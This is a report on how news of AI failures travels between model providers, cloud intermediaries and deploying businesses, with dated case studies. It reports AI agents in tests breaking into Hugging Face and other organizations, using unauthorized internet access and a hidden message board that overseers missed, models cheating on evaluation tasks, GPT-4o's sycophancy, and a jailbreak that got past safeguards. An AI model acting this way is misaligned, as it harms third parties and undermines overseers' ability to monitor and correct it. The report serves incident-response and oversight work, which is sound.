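# How News of AI Failures Passes Between Model Providers and the Businesses That Build on Them

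## Providers, deployers and the information that passes between them

Most businesses that sell AI products build them on another company's foundation model, a large, general-purpose model that many businesses adapt for tasks such as answering customers, reviewing contracts or writing code. A few companies, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, supply thousands of businesses with these models. A fault in a widely used model can therefore appear in thousands of products on the same day, and the people who run those products may learn of it late, from the press, or not at all. Businesses also need to tell the model's developer about harm they see in their own products, because the developer often has no way of seeing it.

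### The supply chain

A provider is a company that develops a model and offers it to others. A deployer is a business that builds a product or service on that model. Deployers often reach the model through an intermediary, a cloud platform such as Amazon Bedrock that hosts models from several providers and sells access to them. The user may be a patient, a job applicant or a programmer, and may not know which model the product uses. The EU's AI Act splits the businesses this report calls deployers into two groups. The company that builds a model into a medical triage tool is a "downstream provider", and the hospital that uses the tool is a "deployer".

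Businesses in the chain generally have contracts only with those next to them, so some of the parties have never dealt with each other. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, points out that a business which reaches a model through a cloud platform has a contract with the platform and may have none with the model's developer. Building one product on top of another adds a further step. Microsoft's Copilot runs on OpenAI's GPT models, so a firm that built a hiring tool on Copilot would be two steps away from OpenAI. AI agents, which call outside services as they work, make the chain longer still. The operator of a web service may not know that the service is part of someone's AI system, because the connection arises only while the agent is running.

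Some providers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, for anyone to download, so they have no customer list. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) describes a looser chain in which hubs host the files, adapters fine-tune them for particular purposes, and application developers build on the results. Once the weights are published, the original developer cannot shut down what others have built with them. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, one such hub, carries more than two million models, and cites research finding that the dependencies between models are often implicit and poorly tracked. A business may therefore use a model derived from a faulty one without knowing it. Services that run open models online for paying customers are an exception, because they can monitor usage and contact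 their customers.

### What each party can see

A provider knows how it trained the model and what its internal tests found. If it serves the model itself, it can also notice the same attack on many customers. A deployer knows what its product is for, who uses it and who has been harmed. Schnurr describes the same split, in which the builders of a system know its setting and how its parts interact, while their suppliers know about coming updates and emerging risks.

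In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) argue that typically nobody observes the whole chain. In their hypothetical example, an employee tells his company's mental-health chatbot that he feels overwhelmed. A database adds his recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the case as a crisis, and an open-weight model writes a reply suited to a crisis. The company ends up with a formal report about an employee who had only had a bad afternoon. The model roughly followed its prompt, so its provider would find nothing wrong if it looked only at that exchange.

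Deployers also say they lack information about the models they build on. In *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), a study of AI vendors' disclosures to public agencies, vendors who build on other companies' models said they were willing to answer questions about training data and model internals but could not get the answers. People in critical infrastructure who were interviewed for *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) described limited visibility into changes that suppliers make upstream. These accounts show that deployers feel uninformed, but not how often a hidden change has harmed one.

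A provider can also see less of how its models are used than one would expect, and what it sees can change within months. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, customers who wanted it on Bedrock had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days and have people review them. For earlier models, that data had stayed with AWS, Amazon's cloud business. The arrangement had changed by November, and AWS's *Data retention* page now states that AWS keeps the content for up to 30 days, may review it, and does not pass it to the model provider. AWS therefore holds the best evidence of misuse for these customers.

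### Four kinds of news

An incident is an event in which a model or the service around it caused harm, or failed in a way that could have. A failure that someone catches before it does harm is a near miss. Usage varies, and *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reserves "incident" for events that have already led to harm, loss or a policy violation, and uses "flaw" for the wider class of conditions that make such events possible. Providers and deployers need four kinds of news from each other, which differ in who hears first and who can act.

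A security breach is an intrusion into the systems or data of a provider, an intermediary or a deployer. The breached organization usually learns of it first, from its own monitoring or from an outsider, and only that organization can fix the vulnerability. Its customers can replace their access keys and warn their own users, but only if someone tells them about the breach.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Outsiders tend to find jailbreaks first, and Longpre and colleagues observe that many go straight onto social media. The provider can retrain the model or add a classifier, a smaller model that screens requests before they reach it. A deployer can filter inputs and limit what the model may do inside its product. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how one such finding disrupted deployers in June 2026. Amazon researchers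 had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. The US government became aware of their report and placed export controls on the model three days after its release. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Every deployer lost access to the model for more than two weeks because of a finding about one technique, although Anthropic's later tests showed that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

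Behavioral regressions are unintended declines in a model's behavior after an update or an infrastructure change. Users and deployers are usually the ones who discover them, since they give the model the same tasks day after day. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes one case in unusual detail. In March and April 2026 the company made three changes to its coding tool, Claude Code: it lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept erasing the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions, and told the model to write less. Users complained from early March, but Anthropic had trouble distinguishing these complaints from the usual ones, and its internal tests did not at first reproduce the problem. It had fixed all three by April 20. The model that other businesses reach through Anthropic's API (the interface their software uses to call it)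 was unaffected. Anthropic was therefore in the position of a deployer with full access to the provider's engineers, and it still needed its users to report the problem. Whoever controls the changed layer has to make the repair. A deployer can sometimes go back to a pinned version, a fixed snapshot of the model that it selects by name, though the servers that run the snapshot can still change.

A misalignment finding is evidence that a model pursues aims or uses methods that its developer did not intend. The provider usually finds it first, because it tests models before release and uses more capable ones internally than it sells. Outside evaluators also find some. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) cite a finding by the research organization METR that models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks, and expect the gap between what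 developers know and what everyone else knows to widen. Only the provider can retrain the model. A deployer can reduce the model's permissions or require a person to approve its actions, but it is unlikely to discover the problem on its own from the logs of, say, a customer-service bot.

One event can belong to several kinds. In July 2026 Hugging Face announced a breach by an autonomous agent, and five days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible, having carried out the breach during an internal test.

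### Down, up, sideways and out

Providers warn deployers about failures, and news travels up the chain when deployers report faults or users complain. It also passes between providers whose models may share a weakness, and to public authorities.

Sharing flaw reports between model providers matters because some jailbreaks work on many companies' models. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Eight of the systems involve some coordination with other organizations, but they found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors, even when the same flaw plausibly affects both. Whoever discovers a flaw must notify each company separately, using forms that require different information, and the customers of any company they don't notify stay exposed.

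The vertical routes can be designed in two ways. In what Schnurr calls a bilateral architecture, each supplier informs the final system builder directly, while in a sequential one, each party informs the next. Schnurr favors the sequential design because nobody can make an agreement with a supplier it cannot identify, while every party knows its immediate neighbors. This argument is convincing for the information Schnurr is concerned with, which builders of high-risk systems need to comply with the AI Act. It is weaker for an urgent warning, because every extra link adds delay and another place where the message can stop, and an intermediary with thousands of customers may not know which of them a given fault endangers.

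The route to authorities is the one people most often confuse with the others. The Frontier Model Forum's issue brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) tries to distinguish three activities. The Forum is an industry body whose members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) already exchange some findings under a voluntary agreement. The brief describes information sharing as a continuing exchange in several directions among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, which depends on trust and needs no triggering event. Incident reporting is a formal, one-way notification to a public authority within a defined period after an event that meets set criteria, usually because a law or order requires it. In incident response, the developer's own teams, with outside help, contain an incident and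 recover from it in real time.

The Forum worries that companies will bring fewer findings to a sharing group if doing so triggers a duty to report them. For the same reason, it would leave near misses mostly to voluntary channels. Its members would have to file the reports, so they have an interest in a narrow duty. Arnold and Llerena make a serious case for a broader one. They argue that if companies report only after grave harm, governments learn little that they would not have known anyway. They would make companies report some alarming events that caused no harm, and would keep the first report short.

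The Forum's scheme has no clear place for notifying deployers of faults. Incident reporting goes to public authorities, so it does not cover telling a deployer about a fault. Deployers are not listed among the parties to information sharing either. The brief includes "affected parties" among the actors in incident response, but does not say when a provider should tell its customers about a fault, or how much it should tell them.

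### How a model fault differs from a software bug

Software companies have spent decades working out how to tell customers about flaws, but their methods may not all suit AI failures. A typical software flaw is in a specific place in the code, where an engineer can reproduce it and fix it by changing a few lines. The flaw then gets a number in a public catalog, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), and anyone who runs the software can look up whether their version is affected.

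Because a model's behavior is probabilistic, the same prompt may produce a harmful answer once and harmless ones the next nine times, so a few outputs prove little about whether a fault exists. The recipient of a report therefore has many grounds for dismissing it. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI vendors' disclosure policies, found seven vendors that exclude attacks resulting from expected model behavior and five that exclude issues that cannot be reproduced. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposed an independent panel to adjudicate reports and an automated process to verify them.

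A provider that serves its model through an API fixes faults on its own servers, so every deployer gets the new behavior whether or not it has heard of the fault. This is fast and spares thousands of firms the work of patching. But without a patch to install, deployers miss the point at which a software customer would read an advisory and ask what the flaw may already have done. With open weights, the provider can publish a better version, but each deployer has to hear about it and decide to switch.

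Some faults have no fix. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) cites adversarial examples, images altered so that a classifier misreads them, which researchers have studied for more than a decade with little progress on a defense. The paper grants that conventional software also has a few such long-lived flaws. When a fix exists, it may change behavior that nobody complained about. In over 99% of cases, Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 blocks the technique that Amazon found, but Anthropic acknowledges that it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The instruction that made Claude Code terser lowered its score on one evaluation by 3%. Deployers therefore need to know about fixes as well as faults.

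There is also no common catalog of model faults. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2021), at the CERT Coordination Center, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, used a thought experiment to explore what would happen if machine learning flaws received CVE numbers. In practice, the numbers have mostly covered only the software around the model. OpenAI (2025) can issue them for its own products, but its policy excludes jailbreaks and other model behavior, and it generally assigns none for problems on its servers. The chipmaker NVIDIA argues that a model's statistical tendencies are not vulnerabilities as CVE defines them, and a working group told the CVE Board that most problems arise in the applications built on models. These objections have merit, because a number for models that users can persuade to misbehave would apply to every model on the market. But two deployers with the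 same problem have no shared name for it, and their reports often lack the details a provider would need to match them. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version and how the user accessed it, but most reporting systems have a structured field only for the model's name.

How to rate severity is just as unsettled. Software vulnerabilities have a standard scoring system, but the scale Anthropic published for jailbreaks in July 2026 was a draft. It runs from 0 to 4 and weighs how far a technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak's score can change over time. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that led a model to the Log4Shell vulnerability would have been severe in December 2021, before anyone else could find it, but rates zero today because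 every scanner detects it. The scale also covers only cyberattacks, so a jailbreak that makes a bank's chatbot promise refunds would score very low, even though the bank would want to know about it.

Other fields have had to settle similar questions. Data-breach laws set deadlines for notice. Industries exchange warnings through information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs), and US law protects companies that share certain cyber threat information. Commercial contracts oblige one party to tell the other when something goes wrong. Each arrangement makes assumptions about who knows of a failure and who can fix it, and several of those assumptions do not hold for AI models. Providers and deployers still have no settled answer on who should be told what, when, and under what protection.

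## Recorded incidents and how long the news took to arrive

News of a failure can arrive late for three reasons. The company may not have noticed the problem, may have noticed it without understanding how serious it was, or may have understood it but not yet told the people affected. The remedy depends on which of these took longest. Better monitoring helps a company notice sooner, but does little if the company has the evidence but misreads it. A legal deadline that starts when a company discovers a breach can only shorten the time the company then takes to tell the people affected.

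Companies have published enough about five incidents to show when most of these steps happened. In two, models under test broke into other organizations' systems. Two more were declines in the quality of a model's answers, and the fifth was a theft of customer data from a supplier. "Recognition" in the table is the day a company understood what was happening or, if it gave no such day, the day of its first fix.

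| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's test intrusions | GPT-4o sycophancy | Anthropic's infrastructure bugs | Mixpanel breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem began | July 11, 2026 | April 2026 (earliest) | April 24, 2025 | August 5, 2025 | November 8, 2025, or earlier |
| First sign | Late May | July 23 | Before launch | Early August | November 8 |
| Recognition | July 20 | July 24 | April 27 | By September 2 | November 9 |
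| Notice to those affected | July 20 | July 27 | Public statement only | September 9 | About November 26 |
| Public statement | July 21 | July 30 | April 29 | September 9 | November 26 |
| First sign to recognition | About 55 days | 1 day | More than 3 days | About 4 weeks | 1 day |
| Recognition to notice | Same day | 3 days | 2 days | 7 days or more | About 17 days |
| Beginning to notice | 9 days | Up to about 3 months | 5 days | 35 days | 18 days or more |
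| Longest delay | Recognizing | Detecting | Recognizing | Recognizing | Telling |

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Hugging Face was an affected third party in this incident. OpenAI was one of its customers, and Hugging Face was not running a product on the OpenAI models that broke into its systems.

The intrusion lasted from July 11 to July 13, 2026, but people at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May an internal team observed an AI agent using an improvised message board and saw cases of internet access that the company had not allowed. The technical report that OpenAI published the same day, August 26, describes two later signs. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a test of the models' hacking abilities, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need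 to stop it. On July 5, after an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of an internal server, and they took the server offline. OpenAI resumed the tests on July 7, and four days later the agents were in Hugging Face's production systems. The leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or appreciate what the agents' communication meant.

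OpenAI did pass on one piece of news quickly. On July 6, a day after opening the incident, it told the software company JFrog about a flaw in JFrog's product that the agents had exploited. Security teams know to report a software flaw to the vendor, and they know the procedure. The agents' behavior was the more important discovery, but there was no comparable routine for reporting it, even within OpenAI. OpenAI has since said it will define which behaviors staff must escalate and who decides on matters such as notifying affected parties.

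Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that an autonomous AI agent had attacked the platform that week and that the company did not know which model the agent ran on. Hugging Face advised everyone to replace their access tokens and promised to contact affected parties directly. One reader asked in the comments whether there was a notification feed for future incidents.

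The next day OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, asked the company whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Neither company knew at the time that OpenAI's agents were the attacker. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on a conference talk by OpenAI, dates this contact to July 16.

OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert at 12:03 UTC on July 19, and responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. They still saw no link to Hugging Face. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account, and they contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials revoked. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to its own breach. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. The two companies compared these details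 and concluded that they were probably investigating the same incident.

Once OpenAI understood the connection, it told Hugging Face the same day and the public a day later. Making the connection depended on a routine request to cancel some credentials. If the companies had compared server and account names when OpenAI first got in touch, they might have made the connection three days sooner, provided Hugging Face had already extracted the names from its logs.

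The 55 days in the table measure how long OpenAI took to grasp what its agents were doing, because in late May there was no breach at Hugging Face to report. The warning to Hugging Face came nine days after the intrusion began. Still, the early signs would have justified stopping the tests, and OpenAI concedes that some of them could have triggered an earlier response. Agents had also used Hugging Face users' exposed access tokens on May 26, though OpenAI has found no evidence linking that activity to the July breach.

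Everyone else learned the details gradually. On July 24, Fortune (2026) reported that neither company had given the exact date of the attack and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions about it. On July 28, OpenAI (2026) updated its public statement to say that the models had also used four accounts on four other services, and that OpenAI was still notifying their owners. Some of these services may therefore have waited over a week longer than Hugging Face for the news.

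Businesses that build on OpenAI's models wanted to know whether the models in their own products might behave this way. The July 28 update partly answered this. The more capable of the two models involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, but the question remained open for the other, GPT-5.6 Sol. On August 26, 36 days after its first statement, OpenAI reported that models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in a follow-up test could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's usual system prompt and surrounding software. This is reassuring for ChatGPT users, but a business that uses the API writes its own prompt and surrounding software, so it cannot assume the same reduction.

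### Intrusions that nobody had noticed

OpenAI's announcement on July 21 led Anthropic to check its own tests. On July 23, Anthropic began reviewing its records and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. By July 24 it had found three occasions on which Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), from the OECD's incident monitor, dates these events to between April and July, so the oldest had gone unnoticed for up to about three months.

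Almost all of this delay was in detection. The evidence was in Anthropic's own transcripts, and staff found it within a day of looking. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the victims had not noticed either, so none of them could have raised the alarm as Hugging Face did.

Anthropic began notifying the three organizations on Monday, July 27, after a weekend had passed since the discovery. When it published its account on July 30, it had reached only two of them. It also informed Irregular that Monday. Irregular is the outside company that ran the test environment and had given the models internet access because of what Anthropic called a misunderstanding. A provider can look up a deployer's account to send a warning, but it may have no contact at an organization that its model broke into.

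The case is also the clearest evidence in this group that a public disclosure can help other companies find their own problems. OpenAI did not need to know that Anthropic had run similar tests, or to send it anything. A private notice to Hugging Face alone would have served Hugging Face just as well, but it would probably have left Anthropic's three incidents undiscovered.

### A change that everyone could see

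The fastest of the five cases concerned ChatGPT. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that some expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behavior was slightly off. But the standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. None of the tests OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

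The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. It began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. According to VentureBeat (2025), OpenAI posted its first statement on its website late on April 29, five days after the rollout began.

The important delay came before the launch, when OpenAI had the testers' impressions but gave them less weight than its numbers. This was understandable, because a company that held back every update that made a tester uneasy would release very little, and OpenAI had favorable results from real users. OpenAI has since said that it will let behavior problems block a launch even when it cannot measure them precisely.

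People recognized the fault quickly after the launch because it was so easy to see. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and many of them were posting examples. Far fewer people would see a fault that appears only when, say, a model summarizes insurance claims.

OpenAI also admitted that it had communicated the update poorly. It had expected the update to be subtle, so it did not announce it in advance, and the release notes contained too little about what had changed. Users who noticed the new tone could not easily tell whether the model had changed or they had just had an odd conversation. OpenAI's account covers only ChatGPT, but the problem is worse for a business running an automated product, because there may be no person reading each answer.

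### Faults too small to stand out

In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure bugs lowered the quality of Claude's answers. This case is the most relevant to this report because the bugs affected the API that other businesses build on, as well as customers of two cloud platforms.

The first bug began on August 5 and sent some requests to the wrong servers. Users started to complain early that month. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) says that the company had trouble telling the first complaints from ordinary variation in user feedback, and opened an investigation in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. By then two more bugs had appeared. The Decoder reports that the bugs were hard to pin down because they produced different symptoms on different platforms. FAUN.dev dates the first repair to September 2.

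The share of requests affected helps explain why this took so long. At first the routing bug affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Since a model's answers vary anyway, a business that checked a few dozen a day would hardly have noticed. The problem grew at the end of August, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports. The share was much lower through intermediaries. Anthropic put the peak at 0.18% of requests on Amazon Bedrock and less than 0.0004% on Google Cloud's Vertex AI.

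These percentages are shares of requests, but about 30% of the people using Claude Code during the period had at least one request go to the wrong kind of server. A deployer whose product makes thousands of calls a day would also have been almost certain to get some bad answers, even at 0.8%.

Anthropic posted the first dated notice on the incident's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), at 00:15 UTC on September 9. The notice named the affected models and gave the start and end dates of two bugs, so that a business could compare them with its own logs. Anthropic also thanked users for the detailed reports that had helped isolate the bugs. But both bugs were already over, so a deployer could use the notice only to find bad outputs it had already passed on. Pinning a model version would not have helped either, because the fault was in the servers.

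The status page was less useful to customers of cloud platforms. It lists Anthropic's own website, developer console, API and coding tool as affected, but does not mention Bedrock or Vertex AI. By FAUN.dev's dates, the routing fix reached Anthropic's own services on September 4, Vertex AI on September 16 and Bedrock on September 18. Anthropic marked the incident as resolved on September 17, a day before the fix reached Bedrock, so a Bedrock customer relying on the page would have had the wrong dates. The harm was probably slight because so few Bedrock requests were going wrong, but an extra two weeks would matter a good deal with a more serious bug.

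The same difficulty arose again with the Claude Code changes of spring 2026. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that complaints came in for six weeks before Anthropic explained them. Both times, Anthropic had no quick way to see that some of the complaints had a common cause.

### A supplier that took two weeks to hand over the data

The breach at Mixpanel, a company that analyzes how people use websites, is the only case here in which somebody recognized the problem almost immediately and the people affected still waited more than two weeks to hear about it. It is included for that reason, although it did not involve a model's behavior.

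Mixpanel detected the attack, which began with fraudulent text messages, on November 8, 2025, according to its *Our response to a recent security incident*. OpenAI used Mixpanel to study visitors to the website where developers manage their API accounts. According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), Mixpanel learned on November 9 that the attacker had exported a dataset containing customer information. Mixpanel told OpenAI it was investigating but did not share the affected data until November 25. OpenAI published its notice the next day and began contacting affected organizations and people.

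OpenAI was therefore responsible for about one day of the delay, and Mixpanel for the other 16. SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users' account data* (2025) reports that Mixpanel had alerted OpenAI soon after discovering the incident. OpenAI might have responded by sending all its API customers a general warning about fraudulent emails. The stolen data included names, email addresses and account identifiers, which are what an attacker needs to write a convincing fraudulent email. The case against such a warning is that OpenAI could not yet say who was affected or what the attacker had taken, and would have worried many customers for no reason. It is unclear how much Mixpanel had told OpenAI by then, so it is hard to judge whether waiting was reasonable.

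SecurityWeek's *OpenAI User Data Exposed in Mixpanel Hack* reports that Mixpanel made its public statement on November 27, a day after OpenAI's. The statement said, "If you have not heard from us directly, you were not impacted." Silence from a supplier is informative only to its direct customers. The assurance may have been true for Mixpanel's own customers, but it was misleading for developers with OpenAI accounts. Their data could well have been stolen, and Mixpanel would never have contacted them because it had no relationship with them.

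OpenAI corrected its notice too, adding on December 19 that the breach had affected a limited number of ChatGPT users as well as API users. The company said it had notified these people individually along with everyone else. For 23 days, its public notice was therefore less accurate than its direct messages, and anyone who relied on the notice to work out whether they were affected could have been wrong.

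### Incidents missing from the record

Five cases are too few to average, and they are not a fair sample because the table includes only cases for which a company eventually published the dates. It cannot include a case in which a provider recognized a problem and never told anyone. The short intervals between recognition and notice in most columns are therefore weak evidence that companies usually tell people promptly.

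In October 2026, AI agents run by the security startup Cathedral got into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details. It also said that its monitoring had caught some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had closed off the access the same day, according to *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (AiSeek, 2026). Anthropic seems to have detected the intrusion quickly, but there appears to be no public record of when, or whether, it told the affected customers, so nobody outside the company can calculate how long the news took to reach them.

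Outside pressure also helped bring about several of the disclosures. Hugging Face had publicly described the July attack before OpenAI knew that it was responsible. ChatGPT's users had made the sycophancy problem widely known, and Claude's users had been complaining for weeks. Anthropic's test intrusions are the exception, since the victims did not know about them until Anthropic came forward. Even so, Anthropic started looking only after a competitor's announcement. Soon afterwards, on August 4, the UK AI Security Institute reported that a Claude model had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during the institute's own testing, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Three organizations disclosed such incidents within about two weeks. This looks more like organizations starting to check than a sudden change in the models, and it suggests that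 earlier incidents at companies that never checked are still unknown.

The companies also wrote most of these timelines themselves and chose which event to count as the first sign. In its account of the July incident, OpenAI was unusually candid about the alerts its staff misjudged. If the account had started with the July 19 alert, as the company's first statement in effect did, the gap between detection and notice would have appeared to be only one day.

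The largest gap in these records is in the news that deployers most need from providers. Of the five incidents, only the infrastructure bugs of 2025 clearly involved a provider telling API customers that the model in their products had been faulty. None shows a provider warning its deployers about a new jailbreak before the jailbreak became public. Providers may send such warnings in confidence, in which case outsiders cannot count them or measure how quickly they arrive.

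## How a provider warns the businesses that use its model

To warn deployers about a fault in its model, a provider has to detect the fault, judge how serious it is, and work out which versions and customers it affects. It then chooses a channel, sends the notice, updates it as the facts change, and closes the case. Each step can fail, and several depend on companies other than the provider.

### From the first sign to the closing message

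Providers find faults through monitoring, tests and complaints, but monitoring can break. In November 2025, OpenAI split a large internal service into smaller ones and misconfigured one of them, so some events went missing from the audit logs, which customers use to see who did what in their accounts. OpenAI explained on its status page that a second, unrelated fault had disrupted its monitoring, and that it had no alert for a drop in log entries. It could not have warned anyone for about three months, until customers complained and it opened an incident on February 19, 2026.

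Severity is hard to judge because the provider often does not know what customers use the model for. Misreading small print in images is a nuisance in a shopping assistant but a danger in a product that reads medicine labels. Whether customers are warned also depends on how staff classify an event. A finding filed under research may eventually appear in a paper, but nobody is responsible for telling customers about it. SiliconANGLE reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had put the Hugging Face breach through its usual process for security incidents, but had handled some activity on a wiki differently because it saw this as another example of misalignment it had already described in its research. OpenAI said its approach changed in 2026, when misalignment began to cause "new types of real-world impact."

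The provider then has to work out which versions have the fault. This is easy if a business uses a pinned version, but harder if it uses a name that the provider reassigns to newer versions. OpenAI's *Changelog* shows that the company pointed the name "chat-latest" to a new version on August 6, October 7 and November 24, 2026. A business that used this name in the fall would need the date of each answer to tell which version produced it. OpenAI recommends other models for production use, which partly avoids the problem.

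Finding the customers can be even harder, and not only for open models. The software industry group BSA (2024), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, explained that when a software company builds a model into an online service, the model's developer typically does not know who that company's customers are. The developer also learns nothing more about a model that a customer runs on its own machines.

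BSA was arguing against draft US guidance that would have asked developers to monitor misuse, and its own members would have had to do some of that monitoring. It pointed out that contracts and privacy policies often stop software companies from looking at their customers' data. That is a reasonable objection to monitoring, but it is a weak reason not to pass on warnings, because a software company can forward an email without reading anyone's data.

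When an intermediary holds the contact list, the provider relies on it to pass on the warning, and it may leave out important details. Even an email sent directly to the business can go to someone who opened the account years ago and has since left. The warning also needs enough detail for the recipient to act on, although with a jailbreak the provider may have to withhold details that would help an attacker.

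Early notices often contain mistakes, and corrections have to reach everyone who received the original, including colleagues it was passed on to. A forum copy of *Deprecation notice*, an OpenAI email about upcoming shutdowns, now includes a correction saying one model is not being retired after all.

Before closing a case, the provider should confirm that the fix has reached every platform and tell businesses what to do about outputs from the faulty period. Anthropic marked its 2025 infrastructure bugs as resolved a day before the fix reached Bedrock. A provider that releases open weights can never fully close a case, because old copies keep running on machines it can't access.

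### The channels in use

Providers already have several regular ways to reach deployers. The table shows what each one covers and whether the provider promises to use it to report a new jailbreak or misalignment finding. A system card is the document a provider releases with a model to describe the model's tests, risks and safeguards.

| Channel | What it covers | How the news arrives | Jailbreaks and misalignment |
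|---|---|---|---|
| Status page | Outages and some drops in quality | Deployers check the page or subscribe | No promise of notice |
| Changelog | New models, features, prices and a few fixes | Deployers check the page | No promise of notice |
| Deprecation email | Shutdown dates | The provider emails active users | Safety concerns can shorten the notice period |
| System card | Tests and safeguards | The provider publishes it with the model | Results known at release |
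| Security advisory | Software flaws and data breaches | The company publishes it or contacts customers | Usually leaves out model behavior |
| Misalignment alert (OpenAI) | Possible misalignment in one conversation | OpenAI's system sends a message to the deployer's server | Only for that deployer's own requests |

Changelogs are the most common channel. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies on what they disclose, found that all 13 companies it assessed publish a changelog. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also disclose a protocol for naming and retiring versions. Six companies, including Amazon and Meta, disclose no such protocol, which makes it harder for a deployer to confirm that it is using the right version.

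A provider can use its changelog to report faults, but this is a small part of the changelog's purpose. OpenAI published about 60 entries between July 1 and November 24, 2026, and labeled only one a "Fix." That entry, dated September 25, covered a bug that had made GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna worse at understanding images. OpenAI advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations and retry the affected work. This was good advice, but OpenAI did not say in the entry when the problem began or what share of requests it affected. The damage was limited because the two models had been on sale for only three days, but a deployer still had to measure the problem itself to decide whether to redo its work from those days.

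OpenAI is much more precise about retiring models. It promises to email customers who are actively using a model before it shuts down. Generally available models get at least six months' notice and specialized variants at least three, while previews sometimes get as little as two weeks. A deployer's software can also look up the shutdown date. Yet on October 14, 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which both appear to be generally available, would shut down three months later, on January 14. This may not break the rule, because OpenAI allows itself a faster timeline for safety or compliance reasons. Customers can at least cite the published rule and ask for an explanation, but they have no such rule to cite when a provider learns of a jailbreak and does not tell them.

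Businesses that use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud have a different timetable. According to Intertwine Systems, which tracks such changes, Microsoft's policy in March 2026 was to give 60 days' notice of general retirements and 30 days' notice of upgrades to preview models. An email from OpenAI could therefore give the wrong date for a product that runs on Azure.

System cards are more useful for choosing a model than for running one. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes the model as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. A deployer deciding whether to upgrade needs to know this, but the comparison covers only the attacks OpenAI had tried when it wrote the overview.

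Companies treat data breaches more urgently than model faults. After the Mixpanel breach, OpenAI promised to notify every affected customer and stopped using Mixpanel. A fault that corrupts customers' work might harm them more than the theft of their contact details, but OpenAI has made no comparable public commitment about such faults.

OpenAI introduced the closest thing to a notice of misalignment, a monitoring service, with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The service checks agents' work for signs that the model has seriously misinterpreted its instructions, and it can alert the deployer or end the conversation. The alert identifies the request and the type of problem, such as possible unintended access to data. It usually includes a short reason, but OpenAI leaves this blank for customers whose data it has agreed not to keep.

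The service does not cover Chat Completions, one of the two main ways to send requests to OpenAI's models. OpenAI's pages are inconsistent about whether it covers all requests sent through the other, the Responses API. *Misalignment monitoring* lists all Responses API requests as monitored, while *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution* lists only those that use certain features. A deployer that receives no alerts may therefore not know whether its agents are behaving well or are not being monitored.

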